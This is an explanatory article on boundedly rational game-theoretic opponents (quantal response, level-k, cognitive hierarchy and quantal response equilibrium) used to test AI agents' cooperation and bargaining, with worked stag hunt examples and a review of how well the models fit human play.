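# Boundedly rational opponents as tests of cooperation and bargaining in multi-agent AI

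## What is a boundedly rational opponent, and why test an AI agent against one?

Behavioural game theory is the study of how people actually play games, rather than how a perfect reasoner would. Since the 1990s, economists have built mathematical models of players who think only a few steps ahead and sometimes choose badly. A boundedly rational opponent is a computer player based on one of these models. For any game, the model gives a probability for each possible move, and the computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. AI researchers use these players to evaluate systems that have to cooperate or bargain with others. The system being evaluated is the tested agent, and the player it meets is the test opponent, even when the two are partners in a cooperative game.

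### The stag hunt

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes his example from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. One hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag takes two. The payoffs to either hunter are these:

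| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

The better choice depends on what the other hunter will do, which neither hunter knows in advance. An action's expected payoff accounts for this uncertainty by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other players are expected to do. Here it is stag when p is above three quarters and hare when p is below. A hunter who has no idea what to expect and gives the two possibilities equal odds should therefore hunt hare, since hunting stag then has an expected payoff of only 2.

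A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. Two hunters who both go for the stag are in equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both go for the hare. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with a probability of three quarters, leaving the other indifferent between stag and hare. The stag equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff than the hare equilibrium, but the hare equilibrium is safer, and a hunter can't tell from the definition alone which one to expect from a stranger.

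That gap matters for AI. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), a survey of work at DeepMind, notes that researchers widely accept Nash equilibrium as the standard of good play in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Optimal play is much less clear when there are more players or when interests partly coincide, as they do in cooperation and bargaining.

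### Mistakes and shallow reasoning

Nash equilibrium also often describes human play poorly, even when the players are professional game theorists (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013, *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*). Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited attention, time and computing power. Models of games represent it with two ideas, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call "cost-proportional errors" and "limited iterative strategic thinking".

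Quantal response, game theorists' term for random choice that favours actions with higher payoffs, assumes that people make fewer mistakes when those mistakes would lose them more. If a hunter puts the chance of meeting a stag hunter at 70%, hunting hare yields 3 and hunting stag yields an expected 2.8, so choosing stag loses 0.2 in expectation. If the chance is 10%, the same mistake loses 2.6. Under the most common formula, with a precision of 1, the hunter wrongly chooses stag 45% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second. A cruder model would have the hunter err at the same rate in both cases, say one time in ten. Precision, usually written λ, measures how sharply choice follows payoffs. At 0 the player picks uniformly at random, and at very large values the player comes close to a best response.

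The contrast grows when there are many actions. In one of the models that Wright and Leyton-Brown compare, the error is of the fixed kind and is spread evenly over all the wrong actions. Suppose a bargainer of this type is dividing 100 coins with someone who will accept any demand up to 60. When this bargainer errs, it is as likely to demand 1 coin as 59 or 61, though a demand for 61 would be rejected. A quantal responder demands 59 quite often and 1 or 61 rarely. The two types therefore behave differently towards a tested agent, even if they err equally often.

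Limited strategic thinking concerns how far a player follows the chain of "she thinks that I think". In a level-k model, a level-0 player does not reason about others at all and, in many versions, picks at random. A level-1 player makes a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. The stag hunt is a poor game for observing a player's level because every level above 0 makes the same choice. Level 1 hunts hare because that is the best response to a random level-0 hunter, level 2 hunts hare because level 1 does, and the same holds for every higher level.

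Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore built games in which each level acts differently. In one game, two players each request a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly 2 less than the other also receives a bonus of 24, and a player who requests exactly 1 less receives a bonus of 8. A player who ignores the opponent requests 70. Level 1 then requests 68, level 2 requests 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

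The two limits are separate, so a test opponent can have either or both. For example, a player can look only one step ahead but always choose the move it rates best, or look ten steps ahead but sometimes choose a worse move by mistake.

### The other candidates

A behavioural model is only one kind of opponent to test an AI agent against. The main alternatives differ in how much they cost, whether another laboratory can repeat the test, how closely they resemble people, and whether researchers can work out what the tested agent should have done.

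| Test opponent | Cost | Repeatable | Resemblance to people | Correct reply computable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the tested agent | Very low | Yes, but each agent meets a different opponent | Usually poor | Only by estimate |
| Equilibrium players | Low in small games, very high in large ones | Yes | Often poor | Yes, once the tester picks an equilibrium |
| Hand-written scripts | Low in simple games, high in complex ones | Yes | Slight | Usually |
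| Imitators trained on human data | Moderate, given the data | Yes | Fair in familiar situations | Only by estimate |
| Live people | High | No | Complete, for the people sampled | No |
| Behavioural models | Low in small games | Yes | Depends on the game and the fit | Yes, in small games |

Copies of the agent are the most convenient partners to test it with, but they are among the most misleading for cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small game trees. In a zero-sum game, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent settles for 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a game with a shared payoff, an agent with the same expectation goes for 8 and gets 1 because its partner doesn't play the matching move. The paper also reports this effect in a simplified version of *Overcooked*,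 a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained by playing with themselves did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with a model of a human player. They showed the same pattern with real people, though less strongly.

One problem with pairing an agent only with its own copy is that it never encounters conventions other than its own. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined *Overcooked* agents trained by the same method from different random starting points. In the same situation, holding an onion just below a pot, some preferred to step left and others to move up to the pot. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) addresses this problem by including a "background population" of agents that the tested agents never encountered in training.

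Such strangers still differ from people, and language models in particular tend to play closer to equilibrium than humans do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites an experiment with a guessing game in which deeper reasoning leads to lower guesses. Frontier models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for humans.

An equilibrium player has a different problem as a test opponent, as the stag hunt shows. Always hunting stag and always hunting hare are both equilibrium strategies, but the best reply to each is to match it, so the tester's choice of equilibrium determines the result before the test starts.

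Scripts avoid this because the opponent's rule is explicit. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested four language models in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, a game in which each player always scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The models faced four scripts: always cooperate, always defect, a coin toss, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used thirteen scripts for cooperation games because every tested model then meets the same opponent behaviour. This consistency is useful, but none of these scripts takes account of the payoffs. If the reward for defecting doubled, tit-for-tat would play exactly as before, whereas a person might well play differently.

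Imitators learn from records of human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained theirs on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Pure imitators play badly in unfamiliar positions, so they added reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the human style, and checked the result against human data. Few games have records on that scale. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and their imitators sometimes got stuck walking into each other until a hand-written rule forced a random move. They also had no formula for the best reply to an imitator, so they estimated it by training another agent directly against the imitator.

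In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rate imitators as not varied enough and unlike the partners an agent will meet in use. Their ratings deserve some caution because the same table gives their own method the best mark on every criterion. The table leaves out behavioural models.

Live people are realistic opponents, but they make tests harder to repeat and score. Zhang and colleagues paid 73 participants an average of $19.46 an hour to play with six different agents. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) brought 234 people into a laboratory to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or another person. A research group can afford studies like these, but it needs new participants for every new version of an agent. Nobody knows the probabilities behind a particular person's choice, so it's uncertain whether the agent replied well. For this reason,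 *Overcooked* researchers have long used artificial partners to screen agents. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) first tested its agents with imitators, self-play agents and random agents, and used the results to decide which ones to test with people.

### What a behavioural model adds

The main advantage of a behavioural model is that the tester knows its exact probabilities and can use them to calculate the tested agent's regret. Regret is the best expected payoff available against a given opponent minus the tested agent's payoff, which here is also taken in expectation. Suppose a test opponent hunts stag 90% of the time, so that the tested agent's expected payoff is 3.6 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. An agent that hunts hare has a regret of 0.6. An agent that hunts stag has a regret of 0, even if the opponent happens to hunt hare and the agent receives nothing,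 because stag was the better choice given the probabilities. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) scores language models this way, computing regret from the simulated opponent's probabilities rather than from the action it happened to take.

The tester can also adjust the opponent's skill. If a quantal responder is sure that its partner will hunt stag, its own best response is stag too. It hunts stag half the time at a precision of 0, about 73% of the time at 1, and about 95% at 3. The tested agent's correct reply switches from hare to stag when the opponent's precision passes roughly 1.1. By raising the precision gradually, a researcher can see whether the tested agent switches at the right point, too early, or never.

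Researchers can also fit behavioural models to human data. Each model has only a handful of parameters, so researchers can estimate them from a modest number of recorded choices and then apply the model to games that nobody has yet played in a laboratory. How well the model predicts play in those games has to be tested. Wright and Leyton-Brown used data on initial play in two-player games, meaning what people do the first time they meet a game, before any feedback. Fitting a model to such data gives no particular reason to trust its predictions for the fiftieth round of a negotiation.

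### Stand-in or probe

There are two quite different reasons for using one of these opponents, and the evidence that would justify one does not justify the other.

A researcher may want the opponent to stand in for people, so that a good score predicts good results with human partners. The model then has to match human behaviour in the game being tested, sometimes very closely. Suppose people in some population hunt stag 80% of the time and the model does so 70% of the time. That is a respectable fit by most standards, but stag is the better reply only when the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time. The best reply is therefore stag against the people and hare against the model, so the agent that does best with humans would score worse on the test. In another game, the same ten-point error might make no difference. Adding random mistakes to a player is not enough to make it human-like.

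A researcher may instead want a controlled probe, an opponent that isolates one ability, such as working out how deeply someone else is reasoning, and need not resemble a real player. Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models against opponents from level 0 to level 9. Earlier games for measuring depth of reasoning stop at about level 4, roughly the highest level that human subjects reach. In some trials the models read a description of the opponent. In others they saw 30 of its past moves, drawn as quantal responses at a precision of 1, 3 or 10. The design requires each trial to have a single correct action, and Zhang and Sarkar verified that all four of their games meet this requirement. *Beyond Successful Play* also states plainly that its simulated opponents are not a new sample of human players. If a language model cannot respond correctly to a level-7 opponent, that shows a limit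 in its reasoning even if it never meets a person who plays that way.

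## How do the main models turn a game into a move?

Every model in this family gives the player an expectation about what the others will do, uses it to calculate the expected payoff of each action, and converts those payoffs into probabilities of choosing each action. The models differ in where the expectation comes from and in how strictly choice follows the payoffs. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, sort them by which assumptions they drop. Standard game theory assumes that players best respond and that their beliefs about each other match how they actually play (mutual consistency). Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop only mutual consistency, quantal response equilibrium drops only best response, and several later models drop both.

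### Quantal response

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea of converting payoffs into probabilities to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. Their answers were partly random when the difference was small. In the simplest rule, the probability of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the total intensity of all the options. Economists replaced intensities with expected payoffs. If the other hunter goes for the stag half the time, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare a payoff of 3, so the rule gives stag a probability of 2/5, or 40%. The rule fails when payoffs are negative. Adding 10 to every payoff also raises the probability of stag to 48%, although a bonus that players receive whatever they choose should not affect their choice.

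The logit formula avoids both problems, and nearly all the opponents in this literature use it:

P(a) = exp(λ·U(a)) / Σ exp(λ·U(b))

Here U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every available action b, including a. With two actions, only the difference in expected payoffs matters. If p is the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag, that difference is 4p − 3, and the formula becomes:

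P(stag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·(4p − 3)))

For p = 0.5 the difference is −1, so at a precision of 1 the player hunts stag 27% of the time.

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that the player misjudges each expected payoff by a random amount and then takes the action that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like distribution called the double exponential, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. Normally distributed errors give a similar formula called probit. The errors can represent mistakes or things the modeller doesn't observe, such as a hunter's taste for venison.

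The economists Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that the equilibrium version of the model can fit any behaviour in any game without the assumption that errors are independent and identically distributed. Goeree and colleagues reply that, under this assumption, the model requires a player with two actions to choose the better one at least half the time.

Evans and Prokopenko use another derivation, in which the player starts from a default way of choosing and the thinking needed to depart from it counts against its payoff. If the default is uniform random choice, the result is the logit formula again. With any other default, each action's weight is multiplied by its default probability. A hunter who hunts stag 80% of the time by default and expects a partner to do so 50% of the time would hunt stag about 60% of the time at a precision of 1. A tester can therefore build habits into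 an opponent without changing the payoffs.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Quantal response does not specify what the player expects others to do. Level-k models specify this with the chain described in the previous section. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's version, level 0 picks every action with equal probability. A player at a higher level makes its best response with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. The population consists of levels 0, 1 and 2 in fixed proportions, and levels 1 and 2 each have their own error rate ε.

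A level-2 player wrongly believes that everyone else is at level 1 and that level-1 players never make errors.

The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, gives players a more realistic view of the population. The usual version assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, so that the share of players at level m is:

f(m) = exp(−τ)·τ^m / m!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps. At τ = 1.12, a value that Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend for a related model described below, 33% of players are at level 0, 37% at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 10% at higher levels. A player at level m knows the relative numbers of players at all the levels below m but wrongly assumes that no one else reasons as far as it does. A level-2 player therefore believes that 47% of the others are at level 0 and 53% at level 1.

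This difference in beliefs can change the move. In Zhang and Sarkar's request game, where asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, a level-2 player in a level-k model requests 66. A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model expects nearly half the others to request 70. It expects to earn about 79.3 by requesting 68 and about 78.7 by requesting 66, so it requests 68, as level 1 does. The request drops to 66 only at level 3. A tester who describes an opponent as "level 2" therefore has to say which model they mean.

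Players in the basic cognitive hierarchy make no errors, so only level-0 players choose randomly. In the stag hunt, everyone above level 0 hunts hare. At τ = 1.12, the population hunts stag 16% of the time, because only level-0 players ever hunt stag and they do so half the time.

### Noise at every level

The quantal level-k model, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, replaces exact best responses with logit ones. At a precision of 1, a level-1 hunter facing a random level 0 hunts stag 27% of the time. A level-2 hunter who knows this has an expected payoff from stag that is about 1.92 lower than from hare (4 × 0.27 − 3 = −1.92), so it hunts stag 13% of the time.

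In the original model, a level-2 player knows that level 1 is noisy but can be mistaken about how noisy. The model has five parameters: two for the shares of the levels, the precisions of levels 1 and 2, and the precision that level 2 attributes to level 1. Suppose level 1's precision is 1 but level 2 believes it is 0.5. Level 2 then expects level 1 to hunt stag 38% of the time, when the actual rate is 27%, and hunts stag 18% of the time itself.

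A level-2 player would also expect stag 38% of the time if it thought that 47% of the others were random level-0 players and 53% were level-1 players with a precision of 1. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the model to human choices, they estimated level 1's precision at 0.16 but level 2's belief about that precision at only 0.05. They suspected that the low figure indirectly represented people who reason about all the lower levels together.

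In the recommended simple form of quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH), players at every level above 0 have the same precision λ and know that they share it. A level-m player works out the average play of levels 0 to m − 1, weighted by their Poisson shares, and makes a logit response to that average. The model's prediction for the whole population is the average play of all levels, weighted by their shares. The model has only two parameters, λ and the Poisson mean τ.

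In the stag hunt at λ = 1 and τ = 1.12, levels 0 to 3 hunt stag 50%, 27%, 18% and 16% of the time, and the population average is 32%, which matches no single level. An opponent that draws a new level for every encounter will hunt stag 32% of the time in the long run, but one that keeps the same level throughout a session will not.

Level 0 strongly affects all these figures, because its own play makes up about half of the stag hunting in the QCH population and every higher level builds on it. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) used a later version called Spike-Poisson, which adds a parameter that raises the share of level-0 players above what the Poisson formula allows. They also questioned whether level 0 should be uniformly random, since even someone who gives no thought to the other players is unlikely to choose an action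 that always gives everyone a very low payoff.

Level-0 players might instead follow simple rules. One is to pick the action with the best possible payoff, which in the stag hunt is stag. Another is to pick the action with the best guaranteed payoff, which is hare. If level 0 always hunts stag, levels 1 to 3 in the quantal level-k chain hunt stag 73%, 48% and 25% of the time at a precision of 1.

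With a uniform level 0, by contrast, players at any level hunt stag at most half the time, whatever the precision. Level-1 players prefer hare, and players at each higher level have even more reason to. An opponent built this way can't represent a population in which most people cooperate, whatever values of λ and τ the tester chooses.

In noisy introspection, a 2004 model by Goeree and Holt, every player reasons through an unlimited chain of beliefs instead of stopping at a level, and each step is noisier than the last. The player's own choice has precision λ₀, its belief about the other player's choice has precision λ₀/t, its belief about the other player's belief has λ₀/t², and so on, with t greater than 1. Far enough along the chain, precision is so low that beliefs are close to uniform, so the starting point makes no difference. With λ₀ = 1 and t = 2, a hunter expects the other to hunt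 stag 35% of the time and hunts stag itself 17% of the time. All players choose with the same probabilities, but each expects the others to be noisier than itself.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In the stag hunt at a precision of 1, the quantal level-k chain that starts from a random level 0 runs 50%, 27%, 13%, 8%, 6%. After that it barely moves, because it is approaching a value that reproduces itself. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag 5.9% of the time will hunt stag 5.9% of the time. That value solves the equation:

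p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 3)))

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point at which each player's probabilities are the quantal response to everyone else's. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined QRE for games in general in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and proved that one always exists. They also showed that, with the logit formula, QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

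Players in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) hunt stag less often than players at any finite level in the chain, even though they are no more precise. Each hunter sees that the other may not hunt stag and becomes more cautious, which makes the other more cautious in turn.

Noise also makes players respond to payoffs that wouldn't affect their choices in Nash equilibrium. The documentation for Gambit, a software package for solving games, gives the example of a matching game (Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*). One player wins when the two choices match, and wins four times as much for a match on the first action as for a match on the second. The other player wins when the choices differ. In Nash equilibrium the first player chooses each action half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other mixture. In QRE the first player chooses the first action 59% of the time at a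 precision (λ) of 1 and 62% at a precision of 2, but the share returns to 50% as precision grows without limit. Raising λ therefore doesn't always move an opponent steadily towards Nash play.

QRE is the only one of these models in which players' beliefs are fully correct, but those beliefs are about other players in the same equilibrium, and a tested agent is not one of them. If the agent hunts stag every time, a QRE opponent with a precision of 1 still expects it to do so 6% of the time and hunts hare. The standard definition also gives every player the same precision, so the opponent acts as if its partner were exactly as error-prone as itself. Some extensions allow the precisions to differ. For example, *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) gives each side of a zero-sum game its own precision.

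The table compares what each model assumes about players' beliefs and what it predicts for the stag hunt. Precision is 1 in the models that use it, τ is 1.12, t is 2, and level-0 players choose uniformly at random.

| Model | What a player expects of the others | Is the expectation correct? | Choice rule | Chance of stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, level 2 | All are level 1 and make no errors | No | Best response, with a fixed error rate | Only by error |
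| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | A mixture of all lower levels | Only about lower levels | Exact best response | 16% across the population |
| Quantal level-k, level 2 | All are level 1 and noisy | No, though it may be right about level 1 | Logit | 13% |
| QCH | A mixture of all lower levels, with their noise | Only about lower levels | Logit | 32% across the population |
| Noisy introspection | Others are noisier than they are | No | Logit | 17% |
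| QRE | The others' actual noisy play | Yes, among QRE players | Logit | 6% |

The four logit models use the same precision, so the spread from 6% to 32% comes entirely from their different assumptions about beliefs and levels. A value of λ therefore means little unless the tester also names the model.

### When there are several equilibria

At a precision of 1, the stag hunt has only one QRE. At a precision of 5, it has three, in which each hunter chooses stag with a probability of nearly 0 (about three in ten million), about 0.83 or about 0.99. The tested agent should hunt hare against an opponent playing the lowest of these equilibria and stag against one playing the highest, so the formula and the precision alone don't determine which opponent to build.

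The middle solution is easiest to rule out because it is unstable. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag 80% of the time, slightly below the middle solution of 83%, will hunt stag only 73% of the time. If the other hunter responds to that, the figure falls to about 41%, and with further responses it soon approaches 0. If the first hunter expects 85% instead, the figure rises to 88% and eventually to 99%. Goeree and colleagues describe the same pattern in a game where two people choose how hard to work and the lower effort determines the result. In that game, the middle equilibrium separates starting points that lead to high effort from those that lead to low effort.

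Researchers usually choose between the two stable solutions by starting at λ = 0, where the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick at random, and following that solution as they raise λ in small steps. In the stag hunt, the chance of choosing stag along this path falls from 50% at λ = 0 to 28% at 0.5, 6% at 1 and 0.3% at 2, and it is practically 0 at 5. The other two solutions appear together at about λ = 3.6 and never connect to this path, which game theorists call the principal branch. Gambit includes functions to trace the branch and to solve for a chosen λ.

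McKelvey and Palfrey showed that this procedure picks out a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that in games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, it leads to the risk-dominant one. In the stag hunt, that means hunting hare, which is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

The principal branch gives every researcher the same answer, but it is a convention rather than a finding about what people do. In the stag hunt, an opponent on this branch becomes less cooperative as its precision increases. The opponent in the previous section became more cooperative as its precision increased, because it was sure that its partner would hunt stag. A tester who wants a skilled and cooperative QRE opponent has to choose the upper solution instead.

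Some rates of cooperation also don't occur in any solution. If both hunters went for the stag 60% of the time, stag would be worth 2.4 and hare 3. Hare would then be the better action, so players who choose the better of two actions at least half the time could not be hunting stag 60% of the time. The same argument rules out every rate above 50% and up to 75%. Goeree and colleagues find a similar gap in their effort game. If a human population's rate of cooperation falls in the gap, a tester needs either another model, such as one with a different level 0, or payoffs that include something the hunters care about besides food.

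### Games played in sequence

Negotiations and many cooperative tasks unfold over several moves. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends QRE to such games with agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE), which treats each decision point as if a separate agent controlled it. Each agent makes a noisy choice based on what it expects at all later points. A player therefore allows for its own future mistakes as well as other players'. For example, a bargainer that intends to reject a poor offer in the third round knows in the first round that it might accept that offer by mistake.

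Suppose the hunters now choose in turn, and the second sees what the first has done. At a precision of 1, the calculation starts from the end:

- If the first hunter chose stag, the second compares 4 with 3 and hunts stag 73% of the time.
- If the first hunter chose hare, the second compares 0 with 3 and hunts stag 5% of the time.
- The first hunter therefore values stag at 4 × 0.73, or 2.92, which is slightly less than the 3 from hare, and hunts stag 48% of the time.

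When the hunters choose in turn, both go for the stag in about 35% of games. When they choose simultaneously, QRE with the same payoffs and precision gives about 0.35%, a hundred times lower. Choosing in turn also removes the problem of several equilibria, because each choice depends only on later ones and working backwards gives one answer. At a precision of 5, the first hunter chooses stag 99% of the time.

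When hidden information or simultaneous moves prevent this simple backward calculation, a game can still have several equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that following the path of equilibria from λ = 0 again selects exactly one in almost every game.

Noise can also produce behaviour that looks generous. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game and take the larger share of a growing sum or pass it to the other. Perfect reasoners stop at the first move, since each expects the other to stop at the next. If the other player might pass by mistake, passing becomes more attractive, and this carries back to earlier moves. McKelvey and Palfrey found that AQRE could account for passing that they had previously explained by altruism. An opponent that passes in a test may therefore have no concern for its partner.

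AQRE's predictions depend on how the tester writes the game down. Suppose the left and right fields each have a hare worth 3, and the partner hunts stag half the time. At a precision of 1, a hunter who first chooses between stag and hare, and then picks a field if hunting hare, hunts stag 27% of the time. A hunter who chooses from a single list of stag, left hare and right hare hunts stag only 16% of the time, because hare appears on the list twice.

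Standard theory treats the two versions as the same game. McKelvey and Palfrey regard the difference as a prediction rather than a flaw, and they report that it matches some experiments in which people played equivalent games in different forms. In a bargaining test, an opponent's behaviour therefore depends partly on which offers are available. If the tester adds many similar offers at the generous end, the opponent becomes more generous. The Gambit software uses the agent version by default when a game is in tree form, but users can tell it to treat each complete plan of play as a single choice, which can also change the probabilities.

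Standard AQRE assumes that all players are equally skilled and know it, so an opponent built from it will not come to expect more mistakes from another player after seeing the first few. Rampal and Stragliotto (2023), in *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relax this assumption by letting players differ in skill and be uncertain about each other's. They also propose a version in which players revise their beliefs about an opponent's skill during the game, although the players are then no longer in equilibrium.

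### The payoff scale

In the logit formula, λ multiplies payoffs, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. If the payoffs double to 8 for the stag and 6 for the hare, a level-1 hunter with a precision of 1 hunts stag 12% of the time instead of 27%, and the rate in QRE drops from 6% to about 0.3%. If the original payoffs are multiplied by five, the game has three QREs at a precision of 1 instead of one. A best responder would play the same way at all of these scales.

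Payoff units may be arbitrary, especially in tests of AI agents, where payoffs are often just points. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest λ = 0.20 as a starting point for QCH, based on games with payoffs in US cents. With this value, a level-1 hunter in the stag hunt chooses stag 45% of the time if each unit is worth one cent, 12% if it is worth ten cents, and about two times in a billion if it is worth a dollar. To describe the same player in dollars, a tester must multiply λ by 100, which gives 20. Wright and Leyton-Brown's illustration mistakenly divides by 100, and a tester who copied it would set λ 10,000 times too low.

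One solution is to convert all payoffs to money. In the experiments that Wright and Leyton-Brown combined, a point was worth anywhere from one to ten cents. Some experiments gave participants a 1% chance of winning $2 for each point, which is worth two cents on average. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all payoffs to expected cents before estimating a common λ. This relies on two assumptions that don't follow from the model: that a cent motivates people equally in every experiment, and that a small chance of a prize motivates them as much as its average value in cash.

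Another option is to divide each game's payoffs by the difference between its highest and lowest payoff, so that every game has a payoff range of 1. This works for points as well as money, but it assumes that the size of the stakes doesn't affect how people play. Goeree and colleagues cite centipede experiments in which people stopped earlier when thousands of dollars were at stake, which suggests that it does.

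Dividing by the range also makes the effect of λ depend on outcomes that hardly ever occur. In the original stag hunt the range is 4, so a precision of 4 on the rescaled payoffs is equivalent to 1 on the original ones. If the tester adds a third action that always pays −96, the range becomes 100, and the rescaled differences between the other payoffs shrink by a factor of 25. Against a partner who hunts stag half the time, this raises the hunter's chance of choosing stag from 27% to 49%, even though the hunter chooses the new action only about 1% of the time.

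Even with a common scale, the right λ may differ between groups of people. Goeree and colleagues found that a λ of 0.4 came close to human choices in both a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players prefer different ways of coordinating. But they warn that there is no general reason to expect a value that works in one experiment to work in another with different participants and payment rules. Rescaling makes opponents respond equally to a given difference on the chosen scale. To make them resemble equally skilled people in each game, a tester would need human data from those games.

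## How well do the models predict human play?

When people play a game for the first time, the better behavioural models predict their choices far more accurately than Nash equilibrium does. The models' errors can still be large enough to change the tested agent's best reply. The fitted parameter values also depend on the games, the participants and the rest of the model.

### Fitting and prediction

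Researchers usually set a model's parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that give the highest probability to the choices people actually made. Suppose three people play the stag hunt once, and one hunts stag while two hunt hare. The model treats all three as level-1 players, who expect their partner to choose at random. At a precision of 0, each choice has a probability of one half, so the likelihood is 0.125. At a precision of 1, the chance of stag is 27%, and the likelihood is 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.144. At a precision of 3, it drops to 0.043. The likelihood peaks at a precision of about 0.69, where the model predicts stag one third of the time.

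Data from one game can't determine two parameters, however many people play it. For example, quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH) predicts that 32% of people hunt stag if precision is 1 and people average 1.12 reasoning steps, but also if precision is 0.65 and they average 2 steps. These two versions make different predictions in other games, so researchers fit the models to many games at once.

A good fit is weak evidence that a model will predict well, because a flexible model can match chance patterns in the sample (overfitting). Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them and scored it on the tenth, until every part had served as the test. They did this for ten random divisions. The ranking of models within a dataset was the same on the fitted games and the held-out games only 45% of the time. One model with eight parameters ranked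 fifth on the fitted games and fourteenth on the held-out games.

The data were split by game rather than by person, so the same participant could appear in both the fitting and test data. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts play in new games, but not its accuracy for new people.

### Five models on ten datasets

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared level-k, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, quantal level-k, noisy introspection and quantal response equilibrium (QRE), with Nash equilibrium as a baseline. Their data came from ten experiments published between 1994 and 2009, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. In 108 of these games, each player had three actions. Most were presented as payoff tables with no story.

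In 82% of the games, at least one player chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium, so the unmodified theory implies that the data are impossible. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a chance that a player picks at random, and the best-fitting value for that chance was well over half. They also scored Nash equilibrium using whichever equilibrium best matched the held-out choices, an advantage no real forecaster has. Even then, it predicted significantly worse than quantal level-k on all but four datasets. One of the four came from senior finance and accounting students, and another included games that the experimenters had picked because people play close to equilibrium in them.

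A model's score is the probability it assigns to the held-out choices divided by their probability under uniform random choice. Scores can be very large because the ratios for individual choices are multiplied together. A model that gives each of 1,000 choices 1.1 times the probability expected by chance would score about 10^41. On the pooled data, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy scored about 10^90 and quantal level-k about 10^109.

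Quantal level-k was the strongest of the five models overall, and on most datasets no other model predicted significantly better. It combines limited reasoning with errors that are less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. Models with only this kind of error (QRE and noisy introspection) predicted better than models with only limited reasoning (level-k and the cognitive hierarchy) on some datasets and worse on others.

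Wright and Leyton-Brown then took quantal level-k apart and tested 29 versions of it. They varied the highest level, what players believe about lower levels, and whether all levels share one precision. Four of the versions show the main pattern:

| Version | Parameters | Score on pooled data, as a power of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k with levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 ± 1.0 |
| Original quantal level-k, levels 0 to 2 | 5 | 108.7 ± 0.6 |
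| QCH with Poisson levels | 2 | 110.5 ± 0.3 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 to 3, one shared precision | 7 | 113.5 ± 1.5 |

The two-parameter QCH model gave the held-out choices a likelihood about 66 times higher than the original five-parameter model did, with three fewer parameters. That gain is small compared with either model's improvement over random choice. The seven-parameter version scored highest, but its score also varied most across divisions of the data. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter QCH for its stability, and two parameters are also much easier for a tester to adjust and explain than seven.

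### How many steps people take

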